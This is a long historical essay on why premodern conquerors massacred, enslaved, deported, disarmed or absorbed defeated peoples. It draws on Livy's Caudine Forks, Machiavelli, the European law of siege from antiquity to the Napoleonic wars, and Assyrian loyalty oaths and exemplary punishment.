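# Why premodern conquerors killed some defeated peoples and disarmed or absorbed others

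## The choices open to a conqueror

A conqueror has to decide what to do with the survivors. From the Assyrian empire of the first millennium BC to the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century AD, victors killed some defeated communities, sold others into slavery, and left many more alive on terms that usually included tribute, troops or hostages. Most of what historians know about these decisions comes from ancient and medieval writers, whose numbers are often unreliable. Some of those writers treated the choice as a problem of statecraft, and one of their best-known discussions concerns a trapped army.

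### The Caudine Forks

In 321 BC Rome was at war with the Samnites, a hill people of southern Italy. Rome's two consuls, the annually elected magistrates who commanded its armies, marched into a valley with only two ways out and found that the Samnites had blocked both. History of War's *Battle of the Caudine Forks, 321 BC* puts the Roman force at no fewer than 18,000 men, or 27,000 if each consul led two legions. The Samnite commander, Gavius Pontius, sent a courier to ask his elderly father, Herennius, what to do with the trapped Romans.

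The story comes from *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation) by Livy, a Roman historian who wrote some three centuries after the event. Herennius first advised the Samnites to let every Roman go unharmed. When they rejected this and asked again, he advised them to kill every one. His son suspected that the old man's mind was failing, but invited him to the council of war to explain himself. Herennius said that releasing the Romans would win a lasting peace with a very powerful people, while killing them would put off war for generations, because Rome would recover only slowly from the loss of two armies. The council asked about a middle course, in which they would spare the men but impose the usual terms of a victor. Herennius replied that this policy "neither procures friends nor rids us of enemies", because the Romans would remember the disgrace and would not rest until they had repaid it.

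The Samnites chose the middle course anyway. They disarmed the Romans and sent them "under the yoke", a ritual in which beaten soldiers stooped beneath a frame of spears. They also took 600 horsemen as hostages. Under the terms summarised in *The Pax Caudina* (Salmon, 1929), Rome had to withdraw its garrisons from land that the Samnites regarded as theirs. In Livy's *Book 9*, the Senate then rejects the agreement, arguing that the consuls had no power to bind the Roman people. Roman armies return and win, and the Samnites realise too late that Herennius was right.

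Much of that sequel is probably invention. Salmon calls the Roman revenge expedition fictitious. The classicist Stephen Oakley, whom Key to Umbria's *Events of 320 BC* quotes, finds no reliable evidence that Rome and the Samnites fought in 320 BC, and no reason to believe that Rome broke the treaty in 321 or 320. Salmon dates the next outbreak of war to 315. If that is right, the middle course gave the Samnites several years of peace, and perhaps also the town of Fregellae, where a Roman colony had helped to cause the war. This is less than Herennius expected from either of his own proposals, but much better than the swift disaster Livy describes. Rome did defeat the Samnites by 290 BC, but it is unclear whether the humiliation of 321 had much to do with it.

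Even if Livy invented it, the advice distinguishes two ways of ending the threat from an enemy. Killing the army would have reduced Rome's ability to fight, while releasing it might have reduced Rome's willingness. Under Pontius's terms, Rome lost some weapons, which it could replace, and thousands of its soldiers gained a reason to want revenge.

The Samnites were also in a weaker position than most conquerors because they had trapped a Roman army in a valley but did not control Rome itself. Once the soldiers had marched home, the Samnites could not watch them, tax them or search their houses for arms, and had only the hostages as leverage. A victor who occupies the defeated people's land can keep reducing both their ability and their willingness to fight again for years.

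### The range of outcomes

Such a victor could choose among at least six courses:

- Killing the whole population. In 479 BC the Persian commander Artabazos captured Olynthos, in northern Greece, led its people out to a lake and slaughtered them there.
- Enslavement. In 364 BC Thebes destroyed its neighbour Orchomenos, killing the men and enslaving the women and children. The Greek word for selling off a captured city in this way, with or without a massacre of the men, is andrapodismos.
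- Deportation. In 241 BC Rome moved the people of Falerii, north of the Tiber, from their old town to a new site.
- Disarmament, the removal of a people's means of fighting. Livy reports that in 319 BC the consul Papirius beheaded the leaders of a revolt at Satricum, took away the townspeople's weapons and left a strong garrison.
- Submission under local rulers, usually with tribute. After its victory of 404 BC Sparta held Athens for a time through an oligarchy of Athenians.
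- Absorption, which makes the defeated part of the victor's own army, tax base or citizen body. Rome gave citizenship to the people of Privernum, south-east of the city, after putting down their revolt in 329 BC.

Victors often combined several of these, as Papirius did at Satricum.

Killing everyone was rare, at least among the Greeks, whose cities were often at war with each other. Schwartz (2026), in *Massacre in Magna Graecia*, counts only four indisputable cases from the late sixth century to the end of the fifth: Samos in about 517 BC, Olynthos, a group of Bithynian settlements in 416 and Selinous, in Sicily, in 409. Enslavement was far more common. Schwartz cites the historian Pierre Ducrey's count of 100 cities that fell after resisting to the end. The victors enslaved the population in 59 of them, and in 25 of those 59 they first killed the adult men. The count excludes cities that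 came to terms, so it can't be used to judge how defeated Greeks were treated in general.

Ducrey and others once included Sybaris in the short list of total massacres. Its neighbour Kroton destroyed this rich Greek city in southern Italy in 510 BC. Schwartz reread the ancient texts and found that they describe the slaughter of a fleeing army, but not what happened to the civilians. Sybarites were living in nearby towns some years later, and in 467 they asked the ruler of Syracuse for help against Kroton.

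Scholars disagree about whether to call any of these acts genocide. The jurist Raphael Lemkin coined the word in the 1940s. The United Nations convention of 1948 applies it to certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group", in whole or in part. *‘Genocide’ and Rome, 343-146 BCE* (Colwill, 2017) surveys the debate. Steven Katz holds that the Holocaust is the only true case to date. Michael Mann argues that genocide was impossible before the modern nation-state, because class mattered more than ethnicity in earlier societies. But the sociologist Leo Kuper wrote, "The word is new, the concept is ancient", a line that opens the textbook chapter *The Origins of Genocide*, and Ben Kiernan has described Rome's destruction of Carthage in 146 BC as the first genocide.

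Specialists in the ancient world have tended to accept the term "genocide" with reservations. Van Wees (2012), in *Genocide in the Ancient World*, treats killing the men and enslaving the women and children as almost the standard Greek form of genocide. Van Wees identifies the usual motive as "conspicuous destruction", a show of force by a power that felt its status was challenged. Colwill concludes that the Romans of the middle Republic did commit genocide, but that racial or ethnic hatred played little part in it and that they did not regularly aim to destroy a group completely.

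The word "group" is part of the difficulty. For many people in antiquity, the community that mattered was a single city, and a victor could permanently destroy it even if most of its members survived as slaves or refugees. Some historians therefore prefer "urbicide", which *Urbicide in the Ancient Greek World, 480–330 bce* uses for the total or near-total destruction of a city. "Elimination" is a plainer term for ending a community by killing its people, or by killing the men and enslaving the rest, whatever the motive.

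### Machiavelli's case against the middle way

In the early sixteenth century, the Florentine official and political writer Niccolò Machiavelli turned Herennius's advice into a general rule. He writes in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* that government means keeping subjects either unable to injure their ruler or without reason to want to. A ruler can achieve the first by taking away every means of doing harm, and the second by treating subjects so well that they would be foolish to wish for a change.

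Machiavelli's model is Rome's settlement with the Latins, its neighbours and former allies, whom it defeated in 338 BC. The consul Camillus told the Senate that it could destroy Latium or make the Latins citizens, and that it should decide while they were still stunned. The Senate went through the towns one by one, rewarding some and breaking up others. Machiavelli contrasts this with his own city's response when Arezzo rebelled in 1502. Florence exiled some of Arezzo's citizens, condemned others to death and stripped all of them of their offices, but left the town standing, when he thought it should have destroyed it. In a later chapter, *That to Use Fraud in Managing War Is a Glorious Thing*, he returns to the Caudine Forks and concludes that Pontius spoiled a fine victory by ignoring his father's advice.

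Machiavelli argues in *The Prince* that a ruler should either treat men well or crush them, because they can avenge a light injury but not a crushing one. He reaches this view by comparing garrisons with colonies. A garrison can use up the whole income of a conquered province, and it makes enemies of everyone as it moves about the country. A colony of settlers costs little and harms only the people whose land it takes. Those people end up poor and scattered, and their neighbours keep quiet for fear of the same treatment.

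In a later chapter of *The Prince*, Machiavelli gives the conqueror of a city used to governing itself three choices: ruin it, live in it, or leave it its laws and draw tribute through a friendly oligarchy. He first concedes that the easiest way to hold a free city is through its own citizens, but he takes most of this back within a few lines. Sparta held Athens and Thebes through oligarchies and lost them both, whereas Rome dismantled Capua, Carthage and Numantia and kept them. He thinks citizens of a republic never forget their old liberty and will rally to it at the first chance, but people who have always lived under a prince are slow to take up arms once the conqueror has wiped out the prince's family.

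Machiavelli picked these few examples to fit his argument, and one of the best fits it badly. He admires Rome's treatment of Privernum. A consul asked one of its envoys what sort of peace Rome could expect if it waived their punishment, and the envoy answered that the peace would last if the terms were good and be short if they were bad. The Senate, impressed, made his people citizens. But Rome punished Privernum at the same time as it rewarded it. Rome had exiled Privernum's senators and confiscated land for its own settlers, as Key to Umbria sets out, and the people probably did not get the vote until after Rome's war with its Italian allies, more than two centuries later.

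Machiavelli's colonies work in much the same way, since they ruin a minority and leave the rest alone. He seems to object only to injuring a people enough to make them hate their ruler while leaving them united and strong enough to rebel, which is a narrower objection than his slogans suggest. He recommends dividing the defeated and treating the parts differently.

Many victors nonetheless chose the half-measures that Herennius warns against. Destroying a people destroyed much of what the war had won. Freeing them unconditionally meant giving up a strong position in return for gratitude, and in Livy's account the Romans needed only a legal argument to escape even a sworn agreement. Herennius's plan of free release would have won the Samnites no concessions on the grievances that had led them to war, above all Roman settlement on land they claimed. Half-measures also let a victor change course,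 since a city that paid tribute one year could still be destroyed the next, while nobody could reverse a massacre.

### Few soldiers, slow news and farmland

Three practical limits pushed in the same direction, and conquerors from Assyria to the Mongols shared them to some degree.

Crooks and Parsons, in *Empires, Bureaucracy and the Paradox of Power*, ask how relatively few imperial officials governed such large subject populations. Much of the answer is that local elites did the work for them. Soldiers were also scarce and expensive. The cost of control is what a conqueror spends on garrisons, surveillance and suppressing revolts to keep a living population obedient. Some places could not be controlled however much a ruler spent. Jack Goldstone and John Haldon, quoted by Heller, observe that every premodern state had gaps in its authority, in mountains and borderlands and among nomads who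 could move their wealth out of officials' reach.

News travelled slowly. In Livy, one of the defeated consuls estimates that lightly equipped horsemen would need three days to ride from Caudium to Rome. Even under the emperors, with good roads and relay stations, the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Ancient Life Letter Perfect* gives the speed of official messages as about 50 miles a day, or up to 170 by the most urgent relays. Word of a revolt 1,000 miles away would take about twenty days to reach the ruler at the ordinary speed and six at the fastest, and an army would still have to march there. This is why Machiavelli wants a conqueror to live in a newly won province, where he can see disorders as they begin instead of hearing of them when it is too late.

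Distance also weakened a ruler's control over his own men. The Persian king Darius told his commander Otanes to hand Samos over unharmed to Syloson, the man he had chosen to rule it. Herodotus reports that Otanes disregarded this and told his troops to kill everyone they caught, man or child. Rulers had a similar problem with tax collectors in peacetime. Ma and Rubin argue that autocrats who could not monitor their agents had to worry that the agents would take so much that the population revolted. Such rulers settled for low official taxes and low official wages, and let collectors take something extra for themselves.

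The last limit on a conqueror's choice was his need for revenue. *The scale of empire* (Scheidel 2021) classes premodern empires as agrarian, in contrast to modern colonial ones. Their revenue came mainly from people working land, so a victor who killed or sold the inhabitants lost that income unless somebody else could take over the farms. At Olynthos, Artabazos had replacements and gave the town to Greeks of Chalcidian descent. Rome had citizens who wanted land, and in 329 BC it settled 300 of them at Tarracina on ground taken from Privernum. A conqueror without settlers needed the defeated alive and working, so he had to leave in place most of the men who might later fight him.

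## The law of siege and when a city lost its claim to mercy

A conqueror who wanted a city's taxes or fighting men first had to get inside its walls, which was easiest if the people inside opened the gates. For more than two thousand years, besiegers encouraged them to do so through the law of siege, the custom that a city that refused to surrender and then fell to an assault had no claim to mercy. This custom affected a large part of warfare. Historian Gavin Daly's *Storm and Sack* cites an estimate that sieges outnumbered battles by ten to one in western Europe between 1550 and 1714.

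### From summons to sack

*Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Daly, 2022) sets out the procedure in early modern Europe, where it is easiest to follow. The attacking commander first summoned the town's military governor to discuss terms. The governor consulted a council of officers, sometimes with a few townsmen, and nearly always refused. The besiegers then dug trenches towards the walls and brought up their guns. They repeated the offer as they advanced, but the longer the town held out, the worse the terms it could expect.

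The last deadline for surrender came when the guns had opened a "practicable breach", a gap wide enough for an assault party to enter. A governor who surrendered then raised a white flag, and the two sides signed a document that normally protected the inhabitants' lives and property. The terms for his garrison ranged from marching out with its weapons, free to fight again, to becoming prisoners of war. If he fought on and the assault succeeded, custom let the attackers kill the garrison and sack the town, which meant plunder and often rape and murder. The Italian jurist Alberico Gentili wrote that cities were sacked when taken but not when surrendered.

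The governor had his own reasons to hold out, since he risked disgrace and occasionally execution if he surrendered early. Frederick the Great of Prussia had the commander of Glatz executed after the Austrians took the fortress in 1760. The inhabitants had the most to lose in a sack but often had little say in whether to surrender.

In *The Sack of Cities* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, Daly lists the traditional justifications for sacking a stormed town: it avenged the men killed in the assault, deterred other towns from holding out, and rewarded the soldiers who had risked their lives. Deterrence was valuable because a town that surrendered early out of fear spared the besieger both time and the heavy losses of an assault. British and Portuguese troops lost 3,713 men storming the Spanish town of Badajoz on a single night in 1812.

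Plunder paid soldiers without drawing on the treasury, though the pay could be poor. In 167 BC the Roman Senate let an army that had just won a war in Macedonia pillage the cities of Epirus, in north-western Greece, without a siege. The Greek biographer Plutarch reports in *Life of Aemilius Paulus* that the soldiers sacked seventy cities and enslaved 150,000 people in one hour, but that each man's share was only eleven drachmas.

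The threat of a sack could also work against the attackers once they were inside the city. Livy describes the Roman capture of Anxur, a Volscian town south of Rome, in the late fifth century BC. The Romans cut down both armed and unarmed people, and the defenders kept fighting because they had no hope of quarter. Then an order went out to harm only those carrying weapons. The whole population threw down their arms, and the Romans took 2,500 prisoners.

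Commanders could not always enforce such orders. In the same historian's account of a war in 190 BC, the people of Phocaea, on the coast of Asia Minor, beat off a Roman assault and later opened their gates on condition that they would not be harmed. The Roman soldiers shouted that the Phocaeans should not go unpunished, and ran off to plunder. Their commander, Aemilius, called after them that armies plundered captured towns, not surrendered ones, and that even in a captured town the decision was his. They ignored him. He protected the free inhabitants by gathering them in the forum, and afterwards gave them back their city, land and laws.

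British officers in Spain two thousand years later likewise insisted that nobody could keep order once the troops were through the breach. This was partly true, since an army that had just fought its way in, often at night, scattered through streets its officers did not know. But it was also a convenient excuse. At Anxur the Roman commander Fabius kept his men away from the spoils until two other armies arrived to share them, so soldiers could evidently wait when their general insisted and they expected to get a share eventually.

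### Deuteronomy, Greece and Rome

The deadline for surrender and the penalty for missing it varied between societies. Chapter 20 of *Deuteronomy*, in the US Catholic bishops' translation, required an Israelite army to offer a city peace before attacking it. If the city accepted, its people owed forced labour. If it refused, the army was to besiege it, kill every male, and take the women, children and livestock as plunder.

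These rules applied only to distant cities. In the cities of six named peoples whose land Israel was to inherit, the army had to leave nobody alive, and the chapter mentions no offer of peace. The stated reason is that survivors would teach the Israelites to worship as they did. Economics probably mattered too. Israel could use labour from a distant city, but it meant to live on the nearby land itself, so it had less need of the people already farming there. The same chapter forbids a besieging army to cut down fruit trees, because the army can eat the fruit.

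Greek victors faced fewer limits. Xenophon, a Greek soldier and historian of the fourth century BC, describes it as a law among all men that the people and property of a captured city belong to its captors. Surrender did not necessarily help, and it did not save the Melians when they gave themselves up to Athens in 416 BC. *Religious Piety and War Atrocities in Classical Greece* argues that the treatment of the defeated depended heavily on the individual general, and that Spartan commanders who took oaths and sacrifices seriously tended to treat them better. That may be so, but the ancient writers who recorded a general's piety were also judging his character, and they may have exaggerated the link between his piety and his conduct.

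Roman custom set an early deadline for surrender. In 57 BC Julius Caesar told the Aduatuci, a people in what is now Belgium, that he would spare them if they surrendered before the battering ram touched their wall and gave up their weapons. In the Roman ritual of surrender, deditio, a community handed over itself and all it owned. The historian Gabriel Baker wrote for HistoryNet in 2020 that a commander could then legally do whatever he liked, but usually imposed a minor penalty and restored the people's freedom and property.

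The statesman Cicero thought the deadline too strict. In *De officiis*, his treatise on moral duty from 44 BC, he argued that the only excuse for war is to live in peace unharmed. A victor should therefore spare enemies who had not fought cruelly and protect anyone who laid down his arms, even after a battering ram had struck the walls.

By the seventeenth century European practice had moved somewhat closer to Cicero's view. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, whom Daly quotes, noted that the Romans accepted surrender before the ram struck, and that armies of his own day still followed the principle. A weak town could now surrender until the bombardment began, and a fortified one until the assault. The later deadline also suited besiegers. Once an early deadline had passed, the defenders had nothing to gain by surrendering, and the attackers would have to fight their way in. If the offer stayed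 open until the guns had breached the wall, the defenders could still accept it just before the assault, when both sides would suffer most.

### Harfleur and Limoges

Gillingham (2012), in *Surrender in Medieval Europe*, notes that the ancient treatment of towns that refused terms lasted a long time in medieval Europe. In the twelfth-century Levant, according to Brosset, a historian of the Crusades quoted in The Jordan Times, victors could kill the men of fighting age in a city that kept resisting, and they imprisoned or enslaved the women and children. Deuteronomy has a similar rule for distant cities. Brosset finds that besiegers rarely broke these limits, whether Muslims were fighting Franks or other Muslims.

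In August 1415 Henry V of England landed in Normandy with about 12,000 men and surrounded the port of Harfleur. The town had some 5,000 inhabitants and a garrison of 250, behind walls four and a half metres thick, according to History Reads' *Siege of Harfleur 1415 AD* (2022). Henry demanded its surrender and cited the biblical law that would entitle him to kill the townspeople if they refused. They held out for more than a month, then agreed to yield if no French army came to relieve them. None came, and they opened the gates on 22 September.

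Henry did not sack the town, although on a strict reading of Deuteronomy its people had lost their claim to mercy when they rejected his first offer. He had good reasons to be flexible. The National Archives' *Campaign and battle* says the siege cost more money and caused more casualties than the English had expected, and an assault would have added to both. He wanted Harfleur as a base, and he still had to march through France. He left some of his men to hold the port and set out in October with about 9,000.

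Limoges, in south-western France, fared worse in 1370. It consisted of two separately walled towns, the City around the cathedral and the larger Castle beside it. The City was on the English side until 21 August, when its bishop handed it to the French Duke of Berry. Edward, Prince of Wales, later known as the Black Prince, arrived in mid-September and demanded its surrender. Professor Moriarty's *Sack of Limoges 1370*, which follows the historian Jonathan Sumption, describes a five-day siege that ended on 19 September, when the prince's miners brought down part of the wall.

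The chronicler Jean Froissart reported that the English then killed 3,000 men, women and children. Modern historians put the number far lower. Richard Barber, quoted in Lortz (2013), accepts about 300 dead, or a tenth of the population. That implies a population of roughly 3,000, so Froissart's figure would mean the English killed almost everyone. Barber points out that papal and French records mention damage to property but no massacre, though a massacre would have made excellent propaganda.

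A letter that the prince wrote from his camp three days after the capture has since been found, and Guilhem Pépin's *The Sack of the “City” of Limoges (1370) Reconsidered* (2023) uses it to reassess the casualties. According to the history blog Murrey and Blue (2018), the letter shows that no more than 100 French soldiers and 200 citizens died. The prince was not a neutral witness to his own conduct, but the total matches the one Barber drew from other sources. Barber thinks Froissart described what people expected to happen when an army stormed a city. If so, his account is good evidence of the custom but unreliable on what happened at Limoges, and the same may be true of other chroniclers' accounts of a sack.

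Even the smaller massacre seems to have failed as a deterrent. Pépin prints a letter in which the French captain of a nearby town reported the fall of Limoges and explained how he was preparing his own town for a siege. The inhabitants of the Castle had watched their neighbours' houses burn. Jean de Saint Blanquat, in a history published by the city of Limoges, writes that the sight apparently weakened local loyalty to the prince's government, and that by the following summer the Castle was negotiating with the French.

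### Broken promises and spared cities

It is hard to say how often victors kept their promises to towns that surrendered. Ancient and medieval writers had little reason to describe a town that surrendered and then went on paying its taxes, so their accounts probably over-represent broken promises. They still record enough of them to show that surrendering was risky.

In one of several Roman cases Baker collects, the consul Gaius Marius surprised the Numidian town of Capsa, in North Africa, in 107 BC. Its leaders surrendered before his men reached the walls, but Marius thought the town too strategically important to leave to people he did not trust. His troops killed the adult men, sold the women and children and burned the town. The Roman historian Sallust called this a breach of the laws of war.

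In another case a consul, Popilius Laenas, attacked the Statellates, a Ligurian people in north-western Italy who were not at war with Rome, and sold them into slavery after they surrendered. Many senators were appalled, partly because they feared other communities would now be slower to surrender. The Senate ordered the captives' release and sent another consul to carry it out. It also backed a special court to try Laenas, but the prosecution came to nothing, and in 159 BC he won election as censor, one of the highest offices in Rome. Fulvius Nobilior, who let his troops plunder the Greek city of Ambracia after it surrendered in 189 BC, received a triumphal parade.

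Rome benefited when its enemies believed its promises, but a general could profit from breaking one and leave his successors to deal with the consequences. The Senate sometimes tried to repair the damage but seldom managed to punish the general responsible.

Later armies also killed people who had surrendered. When the Dutch city of Haarlem surrendered in 1573, the Spanish Duke of Alba had its garrison put to death despite earlier assurances. According to Daly, 2,000 soldiers had their throats cut and more were drowned in the river. In 1737, Russian troops massacred much of the Ottoman garrison of Ochakov, on the Black Sea, after it had raised a white flag and surrendered.

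Commanders also sometimes spared cities that had lost their claim to mercy. At Barcelona in 1714, the Duke of Berwick's army had already fought its way inside the walls when the city's leaders asked for terms. Berwick told them that he now had the power to put everyone to the sword, but he promised them their lives and forbade plunder, and his troops obeyed. Seven years earlier, after his side took the Spanish town of Xativa by storm, he had razed it as a warning to others, so his restraint at Barcelona did not come from a general objection to harsh methods.

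The treatment of defenders also depended on who they were. British troops who stormed three French-held towns in Spain in 1812 and 1813 generally spared the French garrisons, even though the garrisons had refused to surrender once the walls were breached. At Montevideo in 1807, and at Seringapatam and Gawilghur in India a few years earlier, British soldiers killed the Spanish and Indian defenders. Daly's chapter *Garrisons* (2022) attributes the contrast largely to a code of honour that British and French soldiers shared, and that the British did not extend to enemies they thought less civilised. Deuteronomy's two sets of rules also depended on who the enemy was, but they prescribed the worst treatment for the nearest peoples.

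The law of siege is therefore only a loose guide to how victors behaved. It permitted a victor to sack a stormed city but, outside Deuteronomy, did not require him to. A commander who could still get something from the inhabitants often chose not to sack the city.

### How sacking declined

Europe's worst sack of the seventeenth century came in 1631, when the army of the Holy Roman Emperor stormed the Protestant city of Magdeburg. Violence and fire killed an estimated 20,000 people. Sacks became rare in western Europe over the following century. The Duke of Marlborough, Britain's leading general in the War of the Spanish Succession, conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries without storming or sacking a single town.

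Some of the change came from the attackers. Governments now paid and supplied their armies more regularly, which made plunder less necessary, and military writers began to treat humanity towards civilians as part of an officer's honour. Defenders also became more willing to surrender before an assault, which removed the occasion for a sack. Heavier guns made a breached wall very difficult to hold, and a governor could now surrender at that point without disgrace. In 1710 Louis XIV of France reportedly told an officer who had defended Béthune too stubbornly that a man who played the hero at the wrong time made himself a laughing stock.

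Sacks returned when defenders stopped surrendering. Napoleon ordered his governors in 1810 to go on fighting after the enemy had breached their walls, and *Surrender* (Daly 2022) adds that ideas of military honour had been moving the same way for some time. In Spain, British and French armies both sacked towns they had stormed, and in every case the garrison had refused to surrender at the breach. Even in that war, most sieges ended in negotiated surrender. This pattern suggests that eighteenth-century restraint had depended heavily on governors surrendering in time, and that soldiers' behaviour after an assault had changed less than officers liked to think.

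The custom had still changed somewhat. The sack of Badajoz lasted about three days, and British memoirs compare it with the worst in history. Daly estimates that around 125 civilians died, far fewer than its reputation suggests. The soldiers who wrote about it mostly accepted the plunder but condemned the murders and rapes, and some officers stepped in to protect the inhabitants, who were supposed to be Britain's allies. The Duke of Wellington, the army's commander, had been issuing orders against plunder since an earlier sack that year and sent military police into the towns. San Sebastián was still sacked in 1813. General Thomas Graham told Wellington afterwards that only "a different military code" could have prevented it.

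The first such code was the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War. Article 44 made pillage, rape and the killing of inhabitants punishable by death, even in a place taken by force. The 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare prohibited the pillage of any town, "even when taken by assault".

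## Assyrian treaties, public punishment and deportation

From about 911 to 609 BC, the kings of Assyria, whose heartland lay around Nineveh in what is now northern Iraq, had to keep captured cities obedient after their armies went home. By the seventh century they ruled most of the habitable Middle East. Many of their inscriptions, letters and treaties survive, so historians can study their methods in unusual detail.

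### Tribute, client kings and provinces

Tushingham (2024), in *Creating an Empire of Informers*, describes the Assyrian empire as having two tiers. Assyrian governors ran about seventy provinces directly, while client states kept their own rulers. Provinces owed goods as tax and client states owed them as tribute, and both supplied men for labour and war.

A conquered state often became a province by stages. Its king first paid tribute and might swear a treaty of loyalty. If he rebelled, the Assyrians could replace him with someone more dependable, and if that failed they could annex the country. Jonathan Taylor notes in *The Succession Treaties of Esarhaddon*, on the online cuneiform library Oracc, that weaker rulers often asked for a treaty because it protected them against hostile neighbours and rivals for their throne. King Esarhaddon's treaty with Baal of Tyre, on the Phoenician coast,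 which Oracc also translates, included protection for shipping.

The replacement was often a local man. King Sennacherib boasted of giving Babylonia to Bel-ibni, a native of Babylon "who had grown up like a young puppy in my palace". In about 680 BC, the governor of the Sealand, in the far south of Babylonia, attacked the city of Ur, but he had to flee abroad and died there. Esarhaddon gave the post to the rebel's brother, according to the Babylonian chronicle translated in Livius' *ABC 14 (Esarhaddon Chronicle)*.

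Annexation could require repeated campaigns, and the Assyrians sometimes had to settle for less direct control. Radner (2018), in *The “Lost Tribes of Israel” in the Context of the Resettlement Programme*, describes one such case. In 716 BC Sargon II created two provinces among the Medes of western Iran, where snow regularly cut his officials off from Assyria. The Medes rebelled a year later. Sargon claimed to have beheaded 4,000 of their warriors and deported 4,820 people, but his army had to return twice more. The unrest subsided only after 713, when the Assyrians let the local lords keep their power alongside the governors.

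### The oath of 672 BC

Esarhaddon, who ruled from 680 to 669, had good reason to fear disloyalty. His father Sennacherib had been murdered in 681, probably by Esarhaddon's brothers, and Esarhaddon had fought them for the throne. In 672 he named a younger son, Ashurbanipal, as the next king of Assyria, and an older son, Shamash-shumu-ukin, as king of Babylon under Ashurbanipal. He then made his subjects across the empire swear to protect the arrangement.

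The ceremony probably took several days. Ashurbanipal dated it to the 12th of the month, but the surviving copies are dated the 16th and 18th. Each clay tablet bore three seals of Ashur, the chief Assyrian god, and those who swore the oath had to guard it as they would a god.

More than half of the treaty sets out what the swearers had to do in sixteen situations. Anyone who heard an "improper, unsuitable or unseemly word" about Ashurbanipal's claim had to report it to him. Esarhaddon listed the likely speakers, starting with the prince's brothers, uncles and cousins, then governors and courtiers. A later clause added the swearer's own brothers, sons and daughters. If plotters tried to recruit a swearer, he had to seize and kill them if he could, or else report them and help catch them. If rebels captured him, he had to escape and go to the prince.

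To prevent evasion, Esarhaddon's scribes also forbade people to swear with their lips only, pretend to be ill during the ceremony, or perform a ritual to undo the oath. Fathers had to teach the oath to their sons.

The curses take up about a third of the text. The moon god would send leprosy, the sun god would send blindness, and no rain would fall from a sky of bronze. The scribes included the gods of several western cities alongside the Assyrian ones, presumably so that people from those regions would fear a god they knew.

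Tushingham argues that Esarhaddon wanted his subjects to watch each other because he could not watch them all himself. This took few resources and helped him deal with the long distances and slow news that limited every premodern ruler. It also made conspiracy harder to start, because a plotter had to worry that the first person he approached would report him. Letters to the king from Ashur, Babylonia and the western provinces mention the oath, so it evidently reached well beyond the court. Tushingham also sees a response to the oath in chapter 13 of Deuteronomy, which forbids an Israelite to shield a brother, son or daughter who urges him to worship other gods. The chapter gives God the loyalty that Esarhaddon demanded for his heir.

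The arrangement held at first. In 670 Esarhaddon discovered and crushed a plot to replace him with a man named Sasi. When he died a year later, both sons took their thrones without apparent opposition. Esarhaddon's mother still made members of the court swear again, which suggests she doubted that the first oath was enough. The arrangement failed in 652, when Shamash-shumu-ukin, one of the two princes it was meant to install, went to war with his brother.

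### Flayed rebels and palace walls

The kings backed these oaths with exemplary punishment, which is violence against one community meant to change how others behave. Ashurnasirpal II, who ruled from 883 to 859 BC, described his punishments at length in his annals, translated in Oracc's *Ashurnasirpal II 001*. At Suru, in what is now eastern Syria, he flayed the nobles who had rebelled and draped their skins over a pile in front of the city gate. At Kinabu, he claimed, he burned 3,000 captives and left none alive as hostages. At nearby Tela he cut off prisoners' hands, noses and ears, blinded many others, and hung heads from the trees around the city.

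He spared people who surrendered. Survivors from Nirbu, the district around Tela, came down from their refuges and, in his words, "grasped my feet". He returned them to their abandoned houses, demanded more tribute and labour than before, and took their sons as hostages. Destroying the strongholds had frightened the rural population but left people there to pay tribute.

Ashurnasirpal's own annals give mixed evidence on whether terror worked. It seems to have brought in tribute quickly without guaranteeing payment the next year. In 882, the year after the flayings at Suru, the governor of Suhu on the Euphrates brought silver and gold to Nineveh to save his life and his family's, though no governor of Suhu had come to Assyria under earlier kings. But Nirbu, or another part of it, rebelled again before the same campaign was over. The kings of Zamua, in the mountains to the east, submitted in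 881 after Ashurnasirpal destroyed dozens of their towns, but by 880 two rulers there were withholding payment.

The victims' neighbours could see the bodies, but few of them could have read the annals or seen the war carvings that later made Assyria notorious. Collins's *Gods, Heroes, Rituals, and Violence* notes that the war reliefs had small figures and lined the inside walls of dark palace rooms. The courtyard leading to the throne room, which more visitors probably saw, showed people bringing tribute. Scholars have proposed audiences ranging from foreigners on business to the court scholars who helped design the scenes. Collins considers propaganda only part of the explanation, because the carvings also presented the king as a hero who restored order on behalf of the gods.

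Some of the texts were hidden from living readers. At Tushhan, Ashurnasirpal put an inscription inside the city wall, where nobody would find it until the wall came down. He was writing at least partly for the gods and later kings, and had good reason to exaggerate. His cruelties may well have happened much as he described them, but his numbers are less reliable.

### Judah in 701 BC

In the 730s and 720s the Assyrians conquered most of the southern Levant. Koch (2023) describes large-scale atrocities and deportations there, and says the Assyrians watched the surviving rulers and made them send their best goods and men. One of those rulers was the king of Judah. In 701 King Hezekiah of Judah joined a revolt by several Levantine states, and Sennacherib marched against them.

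Twelve carved slabs from Sennacherib's palace at Nineveh show his siege of Lachish, Judah's second city, which had resisted him. His soldiers built ramps up to the walls and pushed siege engines up them, while the defenders threw down torches. The Biblical Archaeology Society describes one scene in which a soldier inside a battering ram pours water over it to put out the flames, while below him the people of Lachish are already walking into exile. Elsewhere, Sennacherib reviews the plunder from his throne.

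Jerusalem survived Sennacherib's campaign. In 2 Kings 18, Hezekiah sends word to Sennacherib at Lachish that he has done wrong and will pay whatever is asked. He hands over 300 talents of silver and 30 of gold, stripping the temple doors to raise it. A senior Assyrian official still comes to Jerusalem's walls with an army to demand the city's surrender. Hezekiah's ministers ask the official to speak Aramaic, the language of diplomacy, but he keeps using the local language so that the soldiers on the wall can understand. He tells them that if they come out, they may eat from their own vines and fig trees until the Assyrians take them away to "a land like your own", with grain, wine and olive oil, where they will live and not die.

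Judean writers composed this speech, but the offer in it is plausible for an Assyrian official, and it gave the defenders a third option besides holding out or dying. The official also bypassed the king and his ministers to address the men who would do the fighting, much as Esarhaddon's oath later applied directly to the subjects of client kings.

Sennacherib's inscriptions agree with the Bible on the main points. He claimed to have taken 46 fortified towns and 200,150 people, and to have shut Hezekiah up in Jerusalem "like a bird in a cage", but he did not claim to have captured the city. Both sources record a tribute of 30 talents of gold, but they differ on the silver, which Sennacherib put at 800 talents. The Bible says an angel killed 185,000 Assyrians in one night. Some misfortune may well have cut the campaign short, because Assyrian kings did not usually leave a rebel on his throne.

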